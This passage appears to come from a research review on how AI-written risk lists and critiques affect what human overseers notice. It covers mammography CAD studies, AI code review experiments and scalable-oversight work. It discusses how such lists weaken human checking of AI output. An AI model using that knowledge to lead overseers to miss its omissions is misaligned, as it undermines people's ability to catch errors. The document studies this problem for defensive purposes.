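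The size of the effect depended on what people would have thought of anyway. People given an obvious idea made much the same suggestions as people given none. Those given a less obvious idea made many more suggestions of that kind and fewer obvious ones. An AI list of obvious hazards may therefore do little harm in this way, since most reviewers would have started with those hazards themselves. A list of unusual hazards would lead reviewers to think of more unusual ones but might leave ordinary problems unexamined. Gettys and colleagues suspect that people will generate only so many hypotheses, which would explain why suggestions of one kind increased as the other kind decreased.

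### When a missing entry is good evidence

Readers who think that an unlisted problem is unlikely may be right. If an AI usually detects a certain fault, its failure to list that fault is evidence that the system doesn't have it. Take 100 systems, of which 20 have the fault. The AI detects the fault in 80 percent of the systems that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of those that don't. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 faulty systems and misses 4. Of the 80 sound systems, it flags 8 and leaves 72 unflagged. That makes 76 unflagged systems, of which 4 have the fault, or about 5 percent. In general,

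P(fault, given no flag) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

where *p* is the probability of the fault before anyone sees the list, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false flags.

An overseer who knew these figures would be right to spend less time looking for that fault. Suppose an hour's search has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault if it is there. Before the overseer sees the list, the search has a 10 percent chance of success, so it is worthwhile if finding the fault would save more than 10 hours of later work. After the overseer sees that the list omits the fault, the chance falls to about 2.6 percent, and finding it would have to save more than 38 hours. The search is then no longer justified for a fault that would take 20 hours to repair, but it is still justified for one that could kill a patient.

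The argument depends on how often the AI detects the particular kind of fault. If it detects only half of the faulty systems, the probability of a fault after no flag is 12 percent instead of 5 percent. If it detects 10 percent, the same rate at which it raises false flags, the probability stays at 20 percent and the missing entry is no evidence that the system is sound. An AI might detect nearly all mechanical faults but hardly any that arise from a resident's confusion. Its average detection rate could still be high, and an overseer who applied that average to both kinds would be far too confident that faults of the second kind were absent.

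A system can also be likely to have at least one unlisted fault even when each is unlikely. If a system could have 20 such faults, independently of one another, and the AI flags none of them, each might still have about a 5 percent chance of being present, which makes the chance of at least one about two-thirds. An overseer who rightly dismisses each unlisted fault could therefore still be wrong to conclude that nothing is missing.

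A detection ratio below 1 therefore does not prove bias, because a reasonable overseer might search less and accept a few more misses. Better evidence would be that overseers cut their search by the same amount for an AI they knew detected 30 percent of faults as for one they knew detected 80 percent. An experimenter could also remove several real faults from a list and tell readers how many were removed. A fault's absence from the list would then be no reason to think it unlikely. If readers still found fewer of the removed faults than people who had the same time and no list, the cause would have to be recall, attention, or time spent on the listed entries.

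Some existing results are evidence against a purely rational explanation. If readers of a pruned fault tree were drawing sensible conclusions from what it omitted, they should have drawn stronger ones from a more credible tree, but Russo and Kolzow found no sign that credibility had an effect. The evidence from Skitka's students is less clear. They underestimated their aid's coverage and still missed many of the events it left out, but they also had to track a moving target, so some of them may have knowingly accepted more misses in exchange for less checking. An experiment could test for this by raising the penalty for a miss, since people who were making that trade deliberately would then check more.

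## Do experts miss more when a machine leaves something unmarked?

In breast screening, researchers can count what people find, which they couldn't do in the fault-tree experiments. Specialists called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests, often with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. Biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer, so researchers can identify the women whose cancers the software left unmarked. They can then calculate a detection ratio from how often readers recall those women with and without the software's marks in view.

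These studies report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom readers recall, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom readers do not recall.

### Cancers the software missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, put together 60 cases, half of them cancers, on which the software had done unusually badly. It had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers. In another 11 it had marked only harmless areas, and in the remaining 9 it had marked nothing. Twenty British screening professionals read the cases with the software's output in view. All of them had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed between 27 and 35 percent of the cancers in each set, and nobody told them that it would miss two-thirds this time.

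They recalled 52 percent of the women with cancer, while readers in ordinary practice recall about 80 percent. The cases might have been hard, so Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other professionals read them without the software. This group recalled 68 percent.

Six senior readers then went back over the cancers, this time knowing where each one was. Their judgments suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. The table gives the results with and without those six.

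| What the software did | Recalled by readers without it | Recalled by readers with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Marked only harmless areas (11) | 66% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Marked nothing (9) | 46% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Marked only harmless areas, visible cancers (9) | 67% | 55% | 0.82 |
| Marked nothing, visible cancers (5) | 54% | 33% | 0.61 |

The detection ratio is therefore 0.46 for cancers in completely unmarked cases, or 0.61 for those that a reader could plausibly have seen. The second figure is fairer, but it is based on five cancers.

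It also rests on a comparison between two groups that Alberdi and colleagues did not form at random, because they decided to recruit the unaided readers only after seeing the first group's results. Correct marks should help, or at least do no harm, yet the readers who had them recalled fewer of the women in the table's first row than the unaided readers did. That gap was not statistically significant, but the unaided group may have been a little better, or more willing to recall. Dividing 0.61 by 0.90 as a crude correction gives 0.68, which is still a substantial loss.

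Ten of the twenty readers who used the software filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. These five had noticed a change in the software's output and taken it for an improvement, but there were fewer marks partly because the software was missing so many cancers. More than twenty years later, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned of a similar problem with newer systems. She said that radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

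### Fewer recalls of every kind

A reader can recall a woman with cancer without having found the cancer. The percentages in the table imply that unaided readers recalled women with the four invisible cancers in unmarked cases about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for readers with the software. The unaided readers had probably reacted to something else on the films. To check how common this is, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues later traced where readers in the earlier trial had drawn their marks (*CAD in mammography*, 2008). Among cancers that at least one reader had missed, 13.5 percent of the recalls were based on an area that wasn't the cancer. So part of the drop from 46 to 21 percent may reflect fewer lucky recalls.

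Readers who had the software also recalled fewer healthy women. When it marked nothing, they recalled 6 percent of the women without cancer, while the unaided group recalled 12 percent. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It measures the first as

*d*′ = *z*(share of cancers recalled) − *z*(share of healthy women recalled)

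where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the five visible cancers in unmarked cases, *d*′ was 1.28 without the software and 1.11 with it. If *d*′ had stayed at 1.28 while recalls of healthy women fell to 6 percent, readers would have recalled 39 percent of the cancers. They actually recalled 33 percent, down from 54. On this rough calculation, about 15 of the 21 lost points came with the reduction in false alarms, and only the other 6 reflect a poorer ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

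Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how much harm a missed cancer does, and relying on the absence of a mark can be rational. But software can also have the opposite effect. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on a set of cases that included 31 cancers missed at earlier screenings. With marks, sensitivity rose from 32 to 42 percent, but the radiologists also recalled 24 percent of the healthy women instead of 17. The same formula gives a *d*′ of 0.50 without the marks and 0.51 with them, so the radiologists caught more cancers almost entirely by recalling more women.

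A drop in recalls of both healthy women and women with cancer could mean that readers demanded more evidence before acting on what they saw. It could also mean that they searched less, since someone who examines fewer areas finds fewer harmless ones to worry about. Alberdi and colleagues considered both explanations in 2004 and could not choose between them. They found a sign of the first in the earlier trial, where the same people had read every case with and without the software. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. There was no such systematic shift for women with cancer.

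### Where readers looked

Eye-tracking can help distinguish a failure to look from a decision to dismiss. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine did this with radiologists looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays without computer aid. If a radiologist's eyes never rested near a missed nodule, the researchers counted the miss as a search error. If the eyes rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, the researchers assumed that the radiologist had not recognized the nodule. They took a longer look to mean that the radiologist had probably noticed the nodule and judged it harmless. About 30 percent of the misses were failures of search, 25 percent of recognition and 45 percent of decision, so the radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

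*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking with a modern AI system. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with AI marks six weeks later. The cases included 40 cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, a detection ratio of 0.55.

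This is close to the 2004 result, and comparing each reader with themselves avoids the problem of mismatched groups. But everyone read without AI first, so anything else that changed between the rounds could have contributed. Here too, readers became less inclined to recall healthy women. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, although false marks might be expected to lower it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, which had marked three areas and given them suspicion scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. Some of the 32-point loss on missed cancers could also come from a general reluctance to recall in the second round.

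The changes in gaze were much smaller than the change in decisions. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14. Taib and colleagues interpret this as "reduced search effort", and losing one fixation could matter if it was the one that would have landed on the tumour. But a rate over the whole reading can't show where the missing fixation would have gone. To tell search errors from dismissals, one would need to know how many of the newly missed cancers the readers had looked at, and for how long. (AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' own abstract attributes those to the cases with false marks.)

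Other experiments give better evidence that marks narrow the search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 examinations with and without AI. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5 percent of the breast area instead of 11.1, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area of the cancer instead of 4.4. Ridley's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports a 2012 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School in which people searched images less completely when software had marked them. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

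There is also evidence of dismissal. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants who had found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the software had marked a different area. The same laboratory has seen this in only some of its experiments. Both effects probably occur, but the eye-tracking results so far don't show which accounts for most of the missed cancers.

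### Why the averages look better

Most evaluations of these systems measure whether readers do better overall, and they often do, or at least do no worse. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, a standard measure of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that readers separated cancers from healthy cases perfectly. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent, just short of statistical significance, and reading took no longer. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that a Swedish trial with 105,934 women found 29 percent more cancers with AI and no more false alarms. These results are good reasons to use the software, but they don't rule out that readers do worse on the cancers it misses, because gains on the cancers it marks can outweigh that loss.

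The earlier British trial shows how an average can conceal such a loss. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) had 50 readers examine 180 cases, including 60 cancers, with and without the software's marks. They randomised the order of the sessions and found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. This could mean that the readers ignored the marks.

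Alberdi and colleagues went through the readers' reports in 2008. The harder cancer cases contained 82 separate areas of cancer, 48 of which the software had correctly marked. When readers could see the software's marks, they identified those 48 areas 1.6 percentage points more often and the other 34 areas 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant. Weighted by the number of areas, the overall change was a drop of only about 1 point, which was not significant.

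This is the best-controlled estimate of the loss, and it is much smaller than the others. The detection ratio depends on how often readers found those 34 areas without help. A loss of 4.7 points gives a ratio of 0.84 if they found them 30 percent of the time, and 0.92 if they found them 60 percent of the time. The 4.7-point loss may understate the effect of a missing mark, because many of the women had more than one area of cancer, and a mark on one could have led a reader to another, unmarked area.

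The loss may also have been concentrated among the best readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) analysed the same trial by reader skill and cancer difficulty. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most discriminating caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The software had not correctly marked 11 of those 15. The six readers had caught about 40 percent of the difficult cancers unaided, so their ratio of aided to unaided detection was roughly 0.64.

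The pattern is plausible, because relying on a weaker aid can hurt a strong reader's accuracy more, but the evidence for it is thin. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing where the effect changed direction. They also ranked readers by their unaided results, so some of the six may have scored well by luck and would have done worse the next time even without the aid, although Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence. They found no significant effect across all the incorrectly marked cancers taken together.

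Experience seems to give some protection against false output from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. But these experts had a wrong rating on the screen to dispute, which they would not have had if the AI had left something unmarked. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were experienced too.

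### How far the ratios carry over

The low ratios, from 0.46 to 0.61, come from sets that researchers had filled with machine errors, while the ratio of around 0.9 comes from a set they had not selected that way. Enriching a set with errors is the only practical way to observe many misses, and it doesn't by itself create a difference between reading with and without marks, since the cases are the same in both conditions. But it does change what readers can expect of the machine. In the 2004 study, readers relied on a system that was far less sensitive than the one they had learned to trust, and they might have searched harder if they had known.

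Cancer is also much rarer in practice than in these studies. Half of the cases in the 2004 study were cancers, as were two-thirds of those in Taib and colleagues' study. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) on the study by Gommers and colleagues, puts the share at about 0.4 percent in a North American screening population. He points out that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer. That applies with or without software, so the ratio could stay the same, but a test set in which half the women have cancer is not enough to assume so.

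An AI asked for hazards nearly always produces some, so an overseer with a risk list is more like a reader whose software marked only harmless areas on a film than one whose software marked nothing. For visible cancers, the 2004 ratio was 0.82 on films with only wrong marks, a much weaker effect than the 0.61 on films with no marks. Perhaps any mark, even a wrong one, stops a reader from treating the case as clear. Some readers may also have called women back because of the wrong mark without seeing the cancer, in which case the true ratio is lower.

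Even that comparison is imperfect, because a risk list usually contains some real problems. The nearest equivalent would be a film with one marked cancer and one unmarked, where the reader had to report both. There is little reason to run that test in screening, because a woman returns for further examination whichever cancer the reader finds, whereas an overseer who finds and fixes one hazard has done nothing about the other.

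## What do reviewers find beyond the problems an AI critique already names?

A program can contain many faults, and finding one leaves the others in place. This makes code review, in which programmers comment on problems in a colleague's code before the project accepts it, closer to an overseer's task than breast screening is. An AI reviewer also produces a risk list in the ordinary sense, because it names problems and explains each one.

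### Starting from an AI's code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how starting from such a list affects a reviewer. They recruited 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed short Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Some issues made the code untidy, such as duplicated code, and others were bugs, such as converting numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

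Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition they had no AI review. In another they started from a review by GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the last they started from a review that listed every planted issue in the program. Tufano and colleagues wrote this review themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatically generated. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition.

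| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all developers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |
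| Confidence in their review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89 percent of GPT-4's points on average. (The averages in the table give 81 percent, which suggests that the developers deleted a larger share of the longer reviews.) Their final reviews were longer than those of unaided developers but contained no more of the planted issues. The extra points were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers raised averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other points averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious issues, including the hexadecimal bug.

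GPT-4's reviews named 42 percent of the planted issues on average, and the developers who started from them added very few. Tufano and colleagues don't report how many of the omitted issues the developers found, but the totals allow a rough estimate of the detection ratio. Out of 100 planted issues, GPT-4 would name 42 and omit 58. If the aided developers kept all 42, they reached 50 by finding 8 of the 58. Unaided developers also found 50. If they found the issues GPT-4 named and the ones it omitted at the same rate, they found 29 of the 58, and the ratio is 8 / 29, or about 0.28.

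The issues that GPT-4 omitted may also have been harder for people to find. If unaided developers found 34 of the 42 named issues and only 16 of the 58 omitted ones, the ratio is 0.5. It reaches 1 only if unaided developers found every named issue or if aided developers deleted many correct comments, and neither seems likely. But the estimate mixes an average with a median and comes from 24 reviews in each condition. In the researchers' statistical model, developers who had the GPT-4 review were almost exactly as likely to report a planted issue as those who didn't, with a margin of error that runs from half the odds to double.

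The results with the complete review suggest a ratio much nearer 1. Developers who started from it kept its 4.0 points and added 5.6 of their own. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, of which about 2 were planted, so they raised about 5.7 others. A list of four fairly serious problems therefore hardly changed how many further problems people reported. These further problems were less severe on average. Developers took 57 minutes with the list and 42 without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but they may have added as many problems partly because they worked longer. An overseer with a fixed amount of time might add fewer.

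Developers who started from GPT-4's review each commented on about as many lines as unaided developers did, but their reviews overlapped more, so together they covered fewer different lines. Three unaided developers who reviewed the Java number converter raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had commented on, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised three such issues. Some of this overlap is automatic, because everyone who reviewed a program this way received the same AI review and kept most of it. The overlap still matters to a team that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed.

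With the AI's review, the developers were barely more confident in their own reviews, and the difference was not significant. False reassurance should have made them surer, so this is some evidence against the simple explanation that people read a list, feel that the job is done and stop looking. The evidence isn't strong, because the confidence ratings hardly responded to real improvement either. With the complete review, the developers submitted twice the share of planted issues, but their confidence averaged only 3.8 instead of 3.5. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how well people understand the code, which a list of problems does little to improve.

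The 89 percent may also overstate how readily programmers accept such comments at work, because the developers could keep a comment without having to change the code. In working projects, programmers leave roughly 60 to 70 percent of AI comments unresolved, according to research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). Some of those comments are presumably correct but not worth the effort of addressing.

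*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared human reviewers with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on real projects. The model raised only 10 percent of the issues that the reviewers had raised. About 40 percent of a sample of its other comments were worthwhile, so the reviewers had missed issues too. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably leave fewer serious issues off its list. But developers might also trust it more and search less, so its detection ratio could be higher or lower than GPT-4's.

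Tufano and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own inspection. They didn't test that order, and it would not save time.

### A colleague's comment as a reminder

An earlier experiment, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), measured more directly whether seeing one problem makes reviewers miss another. In it, 85 developers each reviewed a code change. Some saw an existing review comment about a bug, and others saw no comment. The code contained another bug of the same type and a bug of a different type. The bug of a different type is an unlisted item, so comparing how often the two groups found it gives a detection ratio for a one-item list.

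Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to help developers find the matching bug and to distract them from the other one. It made no detectable difference for three of the four bugs they tested. The exception was a function's failure to check whether it has received an empty value, which reviewers don't normally look for. Developers who saw a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find another, and no less likely to find the bug of a different type.

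About 70 percent of the developers were prone to availability bias in a separate psychological test, so they were not unusually resistant to it. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of bugs they would otherwise overlook. Gettys and colleagues had also found that an unusual suggestion led people to more ideas of the same kind. People in their experiment then had fewer of the obvious ideas, but Spadini and colleagues did not see that drop.

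That is good evidence against the idea that naming any problem makes reviewers overlook the others. It is weaker evidence about AI-written lists, because nine detailed comments might look like a complete review in a way that one comment from a colleague would not. Reading a single comment also takes almost no time away from the code. With 85 developers spread over two code changes and two conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss.

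### What people catch in working projects

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) provides field data on what human reviewers add when an AI is also reviewing. It covers agent instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. The data come from 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes that others can comment on before the project accepts them) across 2,246 projects. A compiler or a test can reject faulty code, but no automatic check can establish whether an instruction in plain English is true or necessary.

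In 139 cases, both a person and an AI had reviewed an instruction file that an AI had written or helped write. In 109 of them (78 percent), the person raised a substantive concern that the AI had missed. People most often pointed out that something was missing, such as a rule or a prerequisite the agent would need. Such concerns made up 24.6 percent of human comments and 5.4 percent of AI comments. AI reviewers commented far more on spelling, formatting and layout.

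People evidently still found other problems when the AI was present. But the figure of 109 isn't enough to calculate a detection ratio, because nobody knows how many of the same 139 files would have drawn such a concern if no AI had reviewed them. The ratio would be about 0.84 if that number were 130, meaning the AI's reviews lowered the rate, and about 1.21 if it were 90, meaning they raised it.

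Comparing these files with others that only people reviewed would not show whether the AI's comments made reviewers overlook problems, because projects choose which changes to send to an AI and which to a person, and may send the most important or troublesome ones to both. Some people may also have commented before the AI did or without reading its comments. Yang and colleagues could count only the concerns that somebody raised, so the remaining 30 files may have had no further problems or may have had problems that everyone missed.

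Yang and colleagues also tested three AI coding agents, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,912 concerns that people had raised and the researchers had checked. The agents recovered 1.3 to 3.9 percent of them. The scoring was strict, since a concern counted only if a passage in the AI's review raised the same concern in the same direction. The task also appears to be unusually hard for AI. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on ordinary code in which single tools recovered 20 to 32 percent of human concerns, and another in which the best tool scored 73 to 77 percent. So how much a person can add to an AI's list depends a great deal on what they are reviewing.

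Some of the AI reviews presented a problem as a strength. One instruction file mentioned an old folder that had never existed in the project. A person flagged the mistake, but an AI reviewer had listed the passage among the file's strengths, as "correct folder structure". About 40 percent of AI comments on instruction files in the field summarized a change without judging it. Experiments that count only omitted problems would miss the effect of such comments. An overseer who reads that a section is correct has a more specific reason to skip it than one who reads nothing about it.

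### Critiques of AI answers

AI safety researchers have studied critiques for a different purpose. As AI systems take on tasks that people find hard to check, an AI critic could help them judge an answer, whether its own or another model's, by pointing out flaws. The field calls this scalable oversight or amplified oversight.

In an early success, Saunders and colleagues (2022) used language models to write critiques of summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than they did unaided. That figure covers all flaws, so people could have become either better or worse at finding the ones the critiques omitted. Suppose a summary has 20 flaws, and someone finds 10 alone and 15 with a critique that names 12. If they accept all 12, they have found 3 of the 8 that the critique omits. Alone, they might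 have found 4 of those 8, which makes the detection ratio 0.75, or only 2, which makes it 1.5.

McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, summarise the result as mixed. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. People may have added nothing to its critiques, or they may have added good points and deleted about as many. Only the first would mean that they had stopped looking for problems themselves. McAleese and colleagues also described a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination, meaning that a critic that reports more real problems tends to invent more as well. A longer list may therefore lead people to spend more of their time on problems that don't exist.

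Both results are too old to show what AI critics can do now. More recent experiments have looked at why people who get help from an AI fail to correct its mistakes.

### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people averaged 75.1 percent. The AI was right on only 60.5 percent of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3 percent. People had the most to contribute on these sentences, and the researchers wanted to know what kind of AI help would improve human judgment rather than worsen it.

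The experiment compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its web searches, the passages it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. One of these groups saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate. The instructions warned in several places that the AI's information could be misleading.

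Showing the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. When the AI was right, these people were right 84 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the unaided group. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. With the verdict alone, any loss in accuracy was not statistically significant.

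People who saw only the searches and selected evidence improved from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their score of 64.0 percent was not really different from the 61.5 percent scored unaided. The opposing arguments neither helped when the AI was right nor did harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence no longer helped them on the sentences where the AI was least confident, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made them significantly less accurate overall. A critique that comes with a verdict may therefore reduce accuracy most among the most experienced overseers. The six strongest readers in the British mammography trial seemed to show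 the same pattern, though the evidence for this was weak.

Jain and colleagues report accuracy on all the sentences the AI got wrong, which combines two kinds of error. The AI could call a false sentence accurate, which is like leaving a flaw off a list, or call a true sentence inaccurate, which is like listing a flaw that doesn't exist. The loss in accuracy could come mostly from people who accepted false alarms, so these results don't separately measure whether people overlook omissions.

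A risk list also differs from a fact-checker's output because it need not include an overall verdict. If a verdict combined with supporting detail misleads people, a plain list of hazards may do less damage than one that ends by declaring the system otherwise sound, as many AI critiques do. The experiment did not compare lists of problems with and without a verdict, so this remains a reasonable guess.

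### Help that works only when the AI is right

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) extended this work to general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave more than 420 people questions from nine sources and compared their answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the main comparison, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. People got the answer right and the model got it wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Human judgment could therefore add only a little at most, even if the AI's answers didn't influence it.

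The researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. It rose by a statistically significant 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point gain on questions it had answered wrongly was not significant.

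Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. People benefited from the AI mainly by adopting its correct answers. But they also did slightly better on the questions it got wrong, so the result doesn't show that seeing the AI's answers damaged their own judgment. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, measured an actual loss. Xu and colleagues also used a small number of questions, and the AI got only about 76 of them wrong.

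The wrong answers still had some influence. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, they sometimes accepted a suggestion without checking it. A reader of a ranked risk list might likewise discount the lower entries and miss problems that are on the list as well as those that are not.

In another condition, GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and referred those it was unsure of to people. This worked well for some tasks, but people's help produced no gain on any of the three sets of questions about deception. The model's lists of smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but never included the main question, whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

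This is an example of an omitted heading, but it does not cleanly test whether the list made anyone overlook the deception. GPT-5-mini combined the smaller answers into the final one, so a person who noticed the deception may have had no good place to report it. This part of the study included only about 30 questions on deception. Accuracy also stayed level instead of falling, which suggests the list was useless for these questions but not necessarily harmful.

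### Checking an answer after seeing it

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more time and access to outside sources correct a misleading critique. In the study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial probability, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on web research. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

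Half of the participants also received a GPT-4-written list of about six questions to investigate. For a translation into Lojban, the list gave high priority to looking up the two verbs that distinguished the answers and lower priority to checking the rest of the sentence. Such a list resembles a risk list because it names places where the answer might be wrong.

The list didn't help participants, who were right 73 percent of the time with it and 74 percent without it. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. This gap disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer and gave people more freedom in how long they searched. The second wave was smaller, so it is hard to tell whether these changes closed the gap.

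The quality of the list explains part of the failure. Experts thought that only about 40 percent of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. But when GPT-4's answer was wrong, they judged that at least one question on the list could have helped expose the mistake. Participants who had the list were still no better at catching those mistakes than those without it. A detection ratio would not capture this failure to benefit from questions that were on the list.

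Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A participant might verify several true statements in the AI's explanation and become surer of its conclusion, even though the mistake was elsewhere. Similarly, an overseer who confirms several entries on a risk list could become surer of the whole list.

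Another ten people answered the questions using web research but no AI help, and were also right 73 percent of the time. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. The group was too small to show that AI help made the best researchers less accurate, but the results are consistent with that.

An earlier experiment by the same team was more encouraging. The team had 192 people each question a language model about four problems, and showed half of them arguments for both possible answers beforehand. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but when the model's answer was wrong, people who had seen them were right more often than people who had not. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the finding needs repeating. Across the whole experiment, people were right 71 percent of the time, but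 would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer.

### How complete do people think the critique is?

Hardly any of these experiments asked people how complete they thought the AI's critique was. Tufano and colleagues asked developers how confident they were in their own reviews, Xu and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answers, and Recchia and colleagues asked for the probability that an answer was correct. These questions don't measure perceived coverage, because a developer can be certain that every comment in a review is right while believing that the review found only half the faults in the program.

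The oversight experiments also usually score a single decision, such as whether an answer is right. Recchia and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* that few studies check whether people who reject a flawed answer found the real flaw. Under that scoring, someone who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless step gets full credit. This matters in oversight because engineers would then repair the harmless step and leave the faulty one.

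Planted faults make both measurements possible, and Tufano and colleagues already had programs that contained them. GPT-4's review of their Python stopwatch program listed no problems, although the program contained four planted issues. Its review of the Java maze generator listed 14, although that program contained only one planted issue. If the researchers had asked developers how many serious problems they thought each review had missed, the answers would have shown whether developers took the empty review to mean the code was sound and the long one to be thorough.

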